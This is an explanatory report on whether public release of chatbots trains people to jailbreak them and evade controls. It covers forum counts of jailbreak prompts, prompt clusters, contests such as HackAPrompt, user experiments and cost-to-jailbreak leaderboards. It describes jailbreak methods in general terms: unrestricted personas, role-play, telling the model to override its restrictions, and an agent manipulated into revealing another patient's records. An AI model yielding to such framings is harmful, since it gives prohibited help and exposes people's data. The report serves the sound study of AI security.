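# Whether public release of AI models trains users in jailbreaking and evading controls

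## What the claim says and the terms it needs

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that was free to the public. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse inappropriate requests and added a filter for some kinds of unsafe content, but its launch announcement warned that the model would still sometimes follow harmful instructions (OpenAI, 2022). By the end of the first day, users had found several ways past the refusals. A blog post, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, soon collected these methods and noted signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards in response. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, lists the event as *Incident 420* and links to eleven posts and press reports. Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* reported in launch week that users could manipulate the chatbot into giving dangerous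 answers. One million people signed up within about a week, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a newsletter article from December 2022.

The claim that public release *trains* users to get past a model's limits is broader than what happened on ChatGPT's first day. According to this claim, free access gives practice to people who would never otherwise have attacked an AI system. They begin out of curiosity, get better at it and teach one another, and their skill outlasts the model they practised on. Some of it then reaches people who mean harm. If the claim is true, releasing a model to the public does harm that no test of that model can reveal, because the harm is to later models, including those of other companies. Screenshots from ChatGPT's first day cannot settle the matter. They prove that some people succeeded, but not how many, or whether any of them learned something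 that would help against the next model.

### Safeguards and ways round them

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop prohibited use. ChatGPT began with refusal training and a filter. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that OpenAI also had account rules, under which users who repeatedly sent its models prohibited requests could expect a warning, a suspension or a ban. Newer models have more layers of safeguards. For Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Anthropic lists safety training, access controls, monitoring that runs separately from the conversation, and classifiers. A classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks the prohibited ones.

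A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. The word comes from iPhone owners who bypassed the phone's restrictions to add their own apps. The broad types of jailbreak are publicly known. Kumari (2026), in *Explained*, lists role-play, disguised wording and gradual approaches over several exchanges, among others. Researchers measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of prohibited requests that a model answers under a given attack. In a test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts that Kumari cites, Anthropic reported that this rate fell from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent with its classifiers in place.

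The most serious kind is the universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of prohibited requests. Counting universal jailbreaks requires a threshold for "wide". In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the security non-profit FAR.AI set it at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity.

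Control evasion is broader than jailbreaking. It means getting around any limit a developer sets on use, such as filters, bans, identity checks, and the marks that label a picture as machine-made. Someone who returns under a new name after a ban has evaded a control without jailbreaking anything. A forum full of advice on opening new accounts is therefore little evidence of skill with models.

### Forms of release

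Public release means making a model usable by anyone, and it takes several forms. ChatGPT was released in 2022 as a free service. A paid interface lets a customer's own software send requests to a model that the developer still runs, and the customer pays per token, which is a word or part of one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens sent to its GPT-4 model and $30 per million returned. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and anyone may download, run and alter them. Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's v3 were leading examples in early 2025. By December 2026 the field also included models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

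The main alternative to all of these is vetted access, in which the developer admits only users whose identity and purpose it has checked. FAR.AI has this kind of access. Its head, Gleave, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that it tests models for many developers before release. A developer can also withhold some of a model's capabilities. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Fable 5 is a restricted version of Mythos, Anthropic's highly capable model for cyber work.

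Solaiman and colleagues' main point is that a model can be available without being accessible in practice. Anyone could download DeepSeek v3, but the recommended hardware cost at least $256,000. Smaller models derived from DeepSeek's work ran on a personal computer. A well-designed chat window lets people with no technical background use a model, including malicious people. This suggests that free chat services do the most to increase the number of people who try jailbreaking. With open weights, nobody can ban or monitor a person who runs the model on their own machine, so that person can practice without limit. But they can also retrain the model to stop refusing, and then they have no reason to learn jailbreaking. An open-weight release could therefore make prohibited use easier while training fewer jailbreakers than a closed service does.

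### Five links and a comparison

The claim is a chain, and any one of its links can fail while the others hold.

| Link | Evidence that can reach it | What the comparison asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access leads people to try | Counts of accounts and forums; interviews | Would the same people have tried on another model? |
| 2. Trying builds attack skill | Experiments and contests that follow the same people over time; interviews | Would they have learned as much elsewhere, or did they arrive with the skill? |
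| 3. People share the skill | Forum archives; case reports from image generators | Would somebody have published the method anyway? |
| 4. The skill carries over to later models | Trials of old techniques on new models; records of who breaks each new release | Do methods from other models work as well? |
| 5. People use it for harm | Criminal and extremist cases; developers' reports of misuse | Could the offender have got the same help without this model? |

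The second link is the hardest to establish. Attack skill is the ability to devise a working jailbreak for a new model. To show that practice produced this skill, a researcher has to observe the same people before and after they practice. A contest with impressive winners does not show this, because the winners may already have been skilled. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society, whom Metz interviewed, placed the jailbreakers of 2023 in a tradition that goes back to the telephone hackers of the 1950s. If she is right, some of the community that formed around ChatGPT already liked to break new tools, and the release would have brought them together without training them.

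Carry-over is the degree to which a technique or skill learned on one model works on later or different models. A skill can carry over even when a particular technique doesn't. Metz found that one role-play prompt that had worked on the original ChatGPT model worked only occasionally on GPT-4, but the person who wrote it may have needed only an afternoon to write another. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology expected this kind of race, in which old jailbreaks fail and new ones appear. Trials that reuse old prompts will miss the skill of writing new ones and so understate the fourth link.

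The right-hand column of the table contains five versions of one question: what would have happened if the developer had kept this model back while other companies released theirs? There were few alternatives to ChatGPT in November 2022. DeepMind had decided against releasing its chatbot Sparrow, on security grounds, and Google was still rolling out LaMDA in a test environment, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI's earlier models already had users, so there would have been some practice in jailbreaking even without ChatGPT, but far fewer people would have had a chatbot to attack that winter.

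The situation was very different by July 2026. FAR.AI tested four leading models and found universal jailbreaks for about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost of finding one on those models above $14,200. Someone who wants to practise, or whom one model refuses, can use another, so removing any single model probably reduces practice only slightly. The likely exception is a model with unique safeguards, because people can learn to beat those only by using that model.

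Developers have begun to build a comparison of this kind into their scales for grading jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale of July 2026 scores a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when the example assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would rate as serious. The same output today scores zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, adopted the same principle in its own draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Both scales cover only cyber attacks and grade the jailbreak rather than what its user has learned, so their logic applies to the training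 claim but their numbers do not. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) also calls the choice of baseline an open question.

Even where the baseline is clear, a single release can have a small effect while public release as a general practice has a large one. Suppose ten developers release similar models, and people would practise just as much on nine as on ten. Each developer could truthfully say that its own release trained nobody, although the ten releases together trained everyone who learned. Evidence about one effect therefore does not carry over to the other.

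### Attack skill and copied prompts

Most of what circulates on forums is finished prompts, and pasting one does not teach a person to write one. The number of posts therefore doesn't show how many users have attack skill. If 1,001 users each report a successful jailbreak, one of them may have written a prompt that the other thousand pasted, or all 1,001 may have worked out their own. One person has attack skill in the first case, and 1,001 do in the second. The difference appears only when the developer blocks every prompt on the forum. In the first case, the users have to wait for the one author to write a new prompt, while in the second, members start posting new ones within days.

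Something close to the first case happened in the winter of 2022–23. A Reddit user named Walker wrote a prompt that gave ChatGPT an unrestricted persona, and over the following weeks it spread far beyond the forum where he had posted it. According to a 2023 Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, some users found within days that the prompt no longer worked, even when they reminded the chatbot of its role. Those who had only the prompt were left without a working jailbreak. The website Jailbreak Chat, which a student named Alex Albert set up in early 2023, also mixed the two groups. Albert wrote jailbreaks and collected others from around the internet, and visitors could add their own, try the ones listed and vote on them. Voting on a jailbreak or following Albert's newsletter, as several thousand people did, shows interest but is not evidence of skill.

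FAR.AI's test gives some idea of how much skill adds to publicly available materials. Its staff collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques, combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran these against each of four models. On Grok 4.5, the random search produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the experts produced 385. If each attack counts once, about 6 per cent of the random attacks and 77 per cent of the expert-guided ones succeeded. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were about 2 and 46 per cent. FAR.AI notes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that some of the techniques came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. Knowing how to combine the techniques therefore mattered a great deal, though some random combinations also worked on the weaker models. The experts were professionals, so their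 success is not evidence that using public chatbots trains people to their level of skill.

The two draft scales also separate having a jailbreak from having the skill to use it. Anthropic rates how easily an attacker can obtain a method separately from how much expertise with language models the attacker needs to use it. In the Frontier Model Forum's version, a jailbreak gets the top mark for ease of discovery if anyone can look it up, and the top mark for ease of deployment if a novice can run it with little effort. A jailbreak with both top marks can do harm even if nobody, except perhaps its author, has learned anything. The training claim is strongest for jailbreaks with the lowest marks on both ratings, where someone must work to find the method and then steer it by hand.

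### The rival claim

Defenders also learn from public attacks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in a post that Metz quotes, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models." Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses, and Brockman's idea is that volunteers do much of that work once a model is public. The developer arguably gains more than the attackers. A company that runs its own service can study attempts from all its users, whereas each attacker knows only their own attempts and whatever others post. One repair also protects the whole service at once, and every attacker whose method it breaks has to start again.

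The rival claim and the first can both be true. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes how the company runs public red-teaming competitions and tests models with the resulting attacks. Such a competition can make entrants better at attacking models while also improving the defences. Evidence of better safeguards therefore does not prove that users failed to learn how to evade them.

The defenders' advantage also depends on their seeing the attack and being able to act on it. A developer cannot monitor a downloaded copy of its model or force a fix onto it. Even on a hosted service, a researcher who finds a jailbreak may have no way to report it. Gleave reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with any concrete process for reporting jailbreaks.

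## Counts of the accounts and forums that share jailbreaks

People who share jailbreaks on public forums leave a record that anyone can count. An early attempt, *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), covered 56,409 posts from r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit group for ChatGPT users, and 9,815 from a similar group, r/OpenAI, as of March 2023. It counted five terms connected with attacks on chatbots and found that most mentions concerned the unrestricted persona from Walker's prompt. A count like this measures how much people talk about jailbreaks, so a complaint that the prompt had stopped working added a mention just as the prompt itself did, and one enthusiast could add dozens.

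The first large count of jailbreak prompts and the accounts that shared them covers December 2022 to December 2023. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources. Of these, 1,405 (9.3 per cent) were jailbreaks, and 803 accounts had shared at least one.

### The accounts of 2023

Shen and colleagues collected prompts from three Reddit groups, three websites, two published datasets and six Discord servers, which are chat groups that people join through an invitation link. They found the servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and checking the 20 largest results for channels that collected prompts. On most sources, they counted a prompt as a jailbreak if the person who posted it had tagged it as one. They treated every post on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a Reddit group for sharing jailbreaks, as a candidate. They then used software to extract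 the prompts that followed each group's standard layout, and two of the researchers reviewed them.

This method misses jailbreaks that someone posted without the tag or explained in ordinary sentences. The labels seem sound, since three people who each classified a sample of 400 prompts agreed almost perfectly. The table gives the result by source, and an account that posted in two places counts in both but only once in the total.

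| Source | Accounts that shared a jailbreak | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPT | 147 | 176 |
| r/ChatGPTPromptGenius | 21 | 24 |
| r/ChatGPTJailbreak | 183 | 225 |
| Six Discord servers | 210 | 469 |
| FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website | 254 | 405 |
| AIPRM, a browser extension with a prompt library | 23 | 25 |
| Jailbreak Chat | no data | 79 |
| Two published datasets | no data | 2 |
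| All sources | 803 | 1,405 |

Only a small fraction of a forum's members share jailbreaks. r/ChatGPT had 2.3 million members at the time, so its 147 sharers were about one member in 15,600. Even on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which people had joined for this subject, the 183 sharers were only 1.4 per cent of some 13,500 members. The others may have copied prompts, asked questions, or joined and never come back.

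The count of 803 accounts leaves out people who only copied prompts from a forum and pasted them into ChatGPT, so it is much too low as an estimate of how many people tried jailbreaking. But it may overstate how many people can write a jailbreak, because it includes accounts that only reposted someone else's prompts.

Of the 803 accounts, 632 (78.7 per cent) shared a jailbreak only once. Shen and colleagues infer that most sharers were amateurs, and add that comments under these posts were often about whether the prompt worked at all. But a single post is weak evidence about the person, because most people who post online post very little. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts on all subjects from 89,346 accounts in that group, or about 1.5 posts each. The jailbreak sharers of 2023 averaged a similar number, about 1.6 jailbreaks each, where the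 source recorded an account. Some may have given up after one attempt, and others may have carried on without posting.

Twenty-eight accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. They made up 3.5 per cent of all accounts but contributed roughly a fifth of the prompts that have a known account. Accounts that shared only once contributed nearly half. Some places had very few sharers; on one Discord server, three accounts had posted all 61 jailbreaks.

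The most prolific account belonged to a Discord user who refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days between February and October 2023. This user joined discussions of strategy and quickly moved from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Of all the cases in the data, this one comes closest to the training claim, which describes someone who keeps practising, discusses methods with others, and moves on to newer models.

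This is still only one account, and its owner may already have been skilled in February 2023. Moving to GPT-4 may have taken new skill, or the old prompts may have worked with few changes, as several of the best ones in the study did.

Few of the jailbreak prompts on FlowGPT were meant for newer models. The site asked users to state which model each prompt was for, and they listed GPT-3.5 for about 90 per cent of the jailbreaks. They listed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, for only 2.7 per cent. Smaller numbers were for Google's PaLM 2 and for models built on Meta's LLaMA. These figures are consistent with people attacking whichever model they already use, but they do not show how many of those people could have attacked another.

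The prompts grew longer almost every month over the year, reaching an average of 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts. The longest appeared in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT and strengthened its security, so their writers were evidently responding to new safeguards. It is less clear whether they were getting better at evading them. In the study's tests, longer prompts were not reliably more successful, and the newest types of prompt did not always beat the older ones. However, those tests mostly used a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, and there is no reason to expect a prompt written to beat November's safeguards to do better against March's.

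### Clusters of prompts and how they spread

Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. For every pair of the 1,405 prompts, the researchers measured how many single-character changes would turn one into the other and converted the result into a similarity score. They linked each pair that scored above 0.5 and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into densely linked groups. Because the clusters depend only on wording, one cluster can contain versions of a prompt altered by many strangers, and one person's prompts can fall into several clusters.

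About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger clusters averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that the larger clusters grew because people passed on prompts that worked and wrote variants of them, while prompts that attracted no interest soon disappeared.

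Part of the difference, however, comes from how lifetimes are measured. A cluster's lifetime runs from its first prompt to its last, so additional prompts can only lengthen it, and a cluster with a single prompt has no measurable lifetime. Large clusters would therefore seem to last longer even if all the prompts worked equally well. Some prompts from small clusters did work about as well as the famous ones. Some measured lifetimes are also too short, because three of the eleven largest clusters were still gaining prompts when the data ended in December 2023.

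The clusters are useful evidence that people edit existing prompts as well as pasting them or inventing new ones. Two texts in the same cluster share much of their wording but differ somewhere, so somebody edited one of them. The edit may have been a new name for the persona or a new paragraph that got a prompt working again after OpenAI blocked it, and similarity in wording cannot show which. People who repair blocked prompts learn something about what a model responds to, but they may still not know what to do when the whole approach stops working.

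Most clusters began on Reddit or Discord and spread from there. The earliest major cluster, built around an unrestricted persona, first appeared in a Reddit prompt-sharing group on 8 January 2023. Variants appeared in other Reddit groups or on Discord about a month later, and the cluster stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept fixing the weakness. Prompts reached the websites last, on average 23 days after their first appearance on Reddit or Discord.

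Some delays were much longer and seem to have been deliberate. One cluster that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found comments in which users explicitly asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. These users understood that developers can read public forums too.

Their secrecy also distorts the counts. The 23-day average includes only prompts that eventually became public, and any prompt that stayed private throughout 2023 is missing from the website figures. The researchers found the Discord servers they studied through a public directory, so groups that never advertised are missing too. These groups probably include more skilled people than the public ones do, since someone with a working method has the most to lose from publishing it. If so, public counts make the activity look more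 casual than it is.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord had supplied between 62 and 100 per cent of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than three quarters, most visibly FlowGPT. Two of the major clusters never appeared anywhere else. Users had begun to package jailbreaks with a model and publish them as ready-made services, which visitors could use without handling the prompt themselves. Such services make prohibited answers available to more people but give each of them less reason to learn jailbreaking. A rise in this kind of sharing would therefore be evidence against the idea that users are picking up attack skill, even though it would increase any count of prompts.

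### Forums from 2023 to 2026

By December 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 members, about 17 times as many as in 2023. Reddit then banned it. According to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025), members received no warning, and the notice on the closed page cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. In the same month, users of the social network X noticed new terms of service that would take effect on 15 January 2026. The terms prohibited jailbreaking and other inputs intended to override safety controls, and X could close the accounts of people who broke the rule.

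PiunikaWeb reports that displaced members were already filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gives no numbers for either. The ban ended the public membership count of the best-known jailbreak forum. Members who left for an invitation-only server are no longer counted but may still be jailbreaking, so a lower public count after December 2025 would not show that the community had shrunk.

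Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats across platforms, describes a jailbreaking community that no longer depends on any one site. Its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios explained the findings in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. Newcomers discover techniques and tools on the anonymous message board 4chan, people develop methods together on Discord, and criminals sell on the messaging service Telegram. Promotion on X leads people to Discord and other development sites, though Aliapoulios cautioned that his view of X was "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

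Aliapoulios also said that jailbreaking was once a niche interest and has since become an ecosystem with a division of labour. That may be right, but the 2023 data cannot confirm it. Shen and colleagues did not search 4chan or Telegram, and the only material they list from X is in a set of 50 prompts taken from images on X and Reddit, none of which was a jailbreak. Their data therefore omit early jailbreak activity on 4chan, Telegram and X. They also found that prompts were already moving from Discord and Reddit to websites that served a different purpose. The best supported part of Aliapoulios's account is the role of Discord. The most persistent user in 2023 was active mainly there, and *PrompTrend* (2025), a project that monitors several platforms for new jailbreaks, traced 42.9 per cent of first sightings to it.

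Research on sexual deepfakes gives some independent support to the idea that platforms have different roles. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) compared a long-running 4chan thread with Reddit communities. People who made images and people who taught others dominated the 4chan thread, where they discussed downloadable model variants and jailbroken general-purpose models. On Reddit, most of the people who shared resources were promoting commercial tools. The paper's description of 4chan differs somewhat from that of Open Measures, which treats it mainly as a place for discovery, but both describe some people who have the skills and others who only need to find them.

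Where people divide the work like this, most participants can rely on copied prompts, but the few who work together on Discord every day can learn more easily than a scattered crowd could. The claim that public release trains users in jailbreaking then applies to a small group, whose size can't be determined from the number of people on Telegram.

Security companies find jailbreak activity in even more places. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, reports that between July 2025 and July 2026 it appeared on forums, GitHub and Telegram channels, and in direct messages, which no public count includes. According to Stevens, whose company sells threat intelligence, the early prompts were noisy, unverified and often useless, and users have since moved from fixed prompts to experimenting with more varied methods. This shift is what we would expect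 if public release trains users, but it could also have happened because better-qualified people arrived.

Very large counts of online posts are especially easy to misread. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report*, a monthly survey by another security company, found 13.6 million posts advertising AI services on Telegram in one October, up from 6.3 million the month before. The figure for Reddit was 10,339. The posts advertised many kinds of AI services in illicit communities, so these figures are not a count of jailbreaks. The number of capable people also cannot plausibly have doubled in a month. Sellers can post the same advertisement thousands of times, and a company that monitors more channels will find more posts.

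### Growth in members and growth in skill

A user created r/ChatGPT one day after ChatGPT's launch, and within months there were groups devoted to getting past its limits. The claim that public release trains users in jailbreaking assumes that access leads people to try and that trying builds skill. The counts are good evidence for the first assumption, but a forum's growth is not enough to establish the second.

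Membership figures include everyone who has joined and not left. A person who subscribed in the spring of 2023, tried one prompt and never returned could still have been among the 229,000 members at the end of 2025. The total could rise for years while the number of active members stayed level, as long as newcomers replaced those who lost interest. A monthly count of active accounts would be more informative, and the share of those accounts that were also active a year earlier would be better still.

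The number of people who use chatbots has also grown, and Dai and colleagues describe ChatGPT's user base as approaching a billion. Suppose that a constant one in 4,000 users joins a jailbreak forum. The forum would have 12,500 members when the service had 50 million users and 250,000 when it had a billion. It would grow twentyfold even if people became no more interested in jailbreaking and no better at it. The real figures for r/ChatGPTJailbreak are about this size. Its growth would be evidence of something beyond the popularity of chatbots only if it had clearly outpaced the growth in users.

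The share of posts on a topic is a partial check on these counts, because it does not rise merely because a forum gets busier. Dai and colleagues sorted r/ChatGPT posts from December 2022 to November 2025 by topic. Topics connected with jailbreaking and content rules often peaked either in early 2023 or around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. A community that grew steadily through practice would more likely produce a steady rise, so these peaks suggest that interest follows events, such as the novelty of the first chatbot or anger at a new model.

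This evidence also has weaknesses. The category combines jailbreaks with complaints about what ChatGPT refuses to discuss, so the peak in 2025 may consist largely of complaints. The week after GPT-5's release was unusual, with about 700 posts a day compared with an average of 125. The data also leave out posts that users deleted or moderators removed, which probably included some jailbreaks. Posts about a topic can also decline in a general forum because people interested in it have moved to a specialised one. Dai and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the decline in posts about programming and role-playing games, and people interested in jailbreaks could use r/ChatGPTJailbreak for most of the period.

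The same study contains a good example of a community that seems to learn. In January 2023, 61 per cent of requests for help on r/ChatGPT asked for guidance or how to use the chatbot. By November 2025 the share had fallen to 26 per cent, while complaints that ChatGPT was not working as expected had risen from 17 to 32 per cent. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that users had developed expertise. That reading is reasonable, and it makes it more plausible that people also learn about a model's limits through ordinary use. But most of the people who posted in 2025 had not posted in 2023. Newcomers may have known what to expect because friends, colleagues or the press had told them, so the group could have become more knowledgeable without any member having learned on the forum.

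The persistent accounts raise a similar problem, because people tend to continue when they succeed and stop when they fail. If 800 people with fixed and unequal abilities started posting jailbreaks, those still posting after 100 days would be better than average even though none had improved. The 28 accounts in the 2023 data may therefore reflect selection, practice or both, and looking only at the accounts that remained would not show which.

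If people learn jailbreaking mainly from one another in public, the ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak should have slowed the appearance of new jailbreaks, at least until members found each other again. It should have made little difference if the capable people were already working in private. Stevens observed the months before and after the ban but does not report a comparison between them. The new terms on X took effect only weeks later, so even a clear drop in early 2026 would be hard to attribute to Reddit's decision alone.

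The 2023 data could support a more direct test because they record when each account posted each prompt. Shen and colleagues measured how well prompts worked by cluster. A researcher could instead measure this by account, running the prompts from each of the 28 persistent accounts, in the order they were posted, against several fixed versions of a model. A rising success rate would suggest that the account's owner improved. The researcher would also compare each prompt with others from the same week, since a person who only reposts other people's best recent prompts would also seem to improve.

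## Experiments, contests and interviews with people who attempt jailbreaks

Forum posts mostly record prompts that somebody thought worth sharing. Researchers have to watch people try jailbreaks to see how they arrive at a working prompt, including the attempts that fail. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) watched 92 people, all previous ChatGPT users, try to jailbreak GPT-3.5.

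### Novices and experts against GPT-3.5

The researchers recruited through social media and word of mouth, and asked each person to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They selected 46 people who rated themselves 1 to 5, whom they called novices, and 46 who rated themselves 6 to 10, whom they called experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts and the other half had to work alone, which made four groups of 23.

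The researchers asked every participant to get the model to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They explained what a jailbreak is but gave no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop when they liked, but they had to start a new conversation for each attempt and could not talk to one another. Human graders scored the responses, giving 0 for a refusal and 2 or 3 for the more detailed answers. The researchers calculated each participant's best score and total score.

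Experts did better on both measures. More of them reached a 2 or a 3, and their totals were generally higher, which suggests that they found several ways to succeed. Some novices never got past a refusal, but novices often succeeded, and Yu and colleagues concluded that inexperienced people could write working jailbreaks. They compared the two groups in charts and reported no significance test for the difference.

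They did test the effect of help from ChatGPT and found no significant difference in the best scores (p = 0.1159, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 12 times in 100). The p-value does not match the test statistic printed beside it, which would give about 0.15 for 92 people, but neither value is significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The printed statistic corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations, and an experiment with 46 people in each group would miss a real effect of that size more than half the time.

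The two groups went about the task differently. Thirty-nine of the 46 novices tried simply asking for the fake story, as did 11 of the experts, and the model refused them all. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and got nowhere. Most experts skipped this stage. Forty-one of them imitated jailbreaks that were already in circulation, often reusing the names of the personas. (The paper prints this as 95.3 per cent, but 41 of 46 is 89.1 per cent.)

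The novices' ideas were more varied, possibly because they had fewer examples in mind. Some of them presented the request as a way to protect people, a disguise missing from the researchers' classification of 448 jailbreaks found online. Everyone who used this approach got at least one detailed answer.

The experts' lead may largely reflect how much it helps to know what already works. Most of them were adapting other people's prompts to GPT-3.5, which jailbreakers had been attacking since 2022, and that is a weak test of attack skill. The study doesn't show whether the experts would have kept their lead against a model that was new to everyone and resisted all the familiar prompts. Participants also rated their own expertise, and few rated themselves 8 or above, so the study contains little about highly skilled people.

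Yu and colleagues did not measure improvement, because nobody took the test twice. Novices who started with a refusal and finished with a detailed answer may have succeeded just because they kept trying, without learning anything. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of working and people learn nothing from their failures, a person who stops after three attempts has a 27 per cent chance of succeeding, while someone who makes twenty has an 88 per cent chance. Participants did make many attempts. The researchers later reused 766 failed prompts from the experiment, an average of more than eight per person.

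The experiment does show that people needed very little training to jailbreak GPT-3.5. Familiarity with jailbreaking helped, but some people who thought they knew little about it and had not been shown an example could do it in one session. Months of practice could not have added much to what the public could get out of that model.

The strongest models of 2026, on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks, are much harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5. Getting one fake news story is easier than finding a universal jailbreak, but a beginner would probably still get much less from those models than the novices got from GPT-3.5. Better safeguards therefore make attack skill more valuable. They may also make that skill harder to pick up casually, because a beginner who sees only refusals gets few clues about what to change.

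Software can replace some of this skill. Yu and colleagues built a system in which one language model repeatedly rewrote the 766 failed prompts and another rated the answers. Within 100 rounds, the system had rewritten 729 of the prompts so that they got GPT-3.5 to write the story. Like the ready-made jailbreak services of 2023, such tools let people succeed without learning to jailbreak.

### Prize contests

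Contests attract far more people than laboratory studies do and give them a reason to try hard. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest with more than 2,800 entrants from over 50 countries and $37,500 in prizes. Entrants worked alone or in teams of up to four on ten challenges. In each challenge, a model was given an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and entrants had to make it print a specific phrase or reveal a hidden key instead.

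Because the phrase was harmless, the organisers could score entries automatically without collecting dangerous material. It also meant that entrants had to override a model's instructions, but not its refusal to help with something harmful. The two skills overlap, but a person could be better at one than the other.

The organisers had followed best practice at the time and believed their challenges were robust. Entrants solved nine of the ten within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis as input.

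Entrants could test prompts in a practice area before submitting any for points. Of the 560,161 prompts tried there, 43,295 (7.7 per cent) worked, compared with 83.2 per cent of the 41,596 prompts submitted. People naturally submit what has already worked for them, so the higher rate does not show that practice improved their skill. Someone who succeeded once in 13 attempts and submitted only that prompt would go from 7.7 to 100 per cent without improving.

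A rising success rate for the same person would be better evidence of learning. But the prompts from the practice area are completely anonymous, so nobody can use them to check whether people improved with repeated play or how far success was concentrated among a few entrants. There were about 200 practice prompts and 15 successes per entrant, but a few hundred enthusiasts could have produced most of both.

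Entrants showed some signs of adapting as a group. Average prompt length jumped at several points, which Schulhoff and colleagues attribute to the discovery of a new technique. It then fell as the deadline approached and people trimmed their entries, since the scoring rewarded short prompts. Some teams built software to share prompts and test them in bulk. These entrants evidently got better at the contest, though trimming a prompt that already works is a smaller achievement than finding one.

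Rewards also affected which models people attacked. The organisers expected GPT-3 to be the most popular of the three models, since it was the default and had fewer defences than ChatGPT. They offered double points for success against ChatGPT and a separate $2,000 prize for the best entry using Google's FLAN-T5. Entrants made 276,506 practice attempts on ChatGPT and 227,801 on FLAN-T5, but only 55,854 on GPT-3. A contest can therefore generate practice that would not have happened otherwise and direct it at a particular model, so contest figures are a poor guide to what people do with a chatbot when they are not offered rewards.

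Gray Swan runs its contests on a permanent platform called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public challenge there in which people competed for money to make AI agents, models that can act through other software, break their rules. In one example, an attacker got a medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's records. Submissions go into benchmarks and live leaderboards. If entrants keep the same accounts between contests, Gray Swan could check whether returning entrants do better against new models than they did against old ones.

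Techniques that entrants discover can also remain in use after the entrants lose interest. Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from the Arena. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer hired Gray Swan to test the model with Shade before release. Shade attempted each scenario up to 200 times, to approximate the pressure that a skilled human attacker could apply. The techniques persist here in software that testers use, whereas the training claim is about skill that members of the public retain.

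Contests attract people who are especially keen. The HackAPrompt organisers answered entrants' questions in a Discord group about prompting that had more than 20,000 members, several times the number who entered the contest. Those who entered were presumably more interested than the rest, and those who kept going for weeks more interested still. If scores rise from one contest to the next, better people may be entering. The winners are an even narrower group: four of the ten people who wrote the HackAPrompt paper had won prizes in the contest, and all four gave a university as their affiliation.

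### How jailbreakers say they learned

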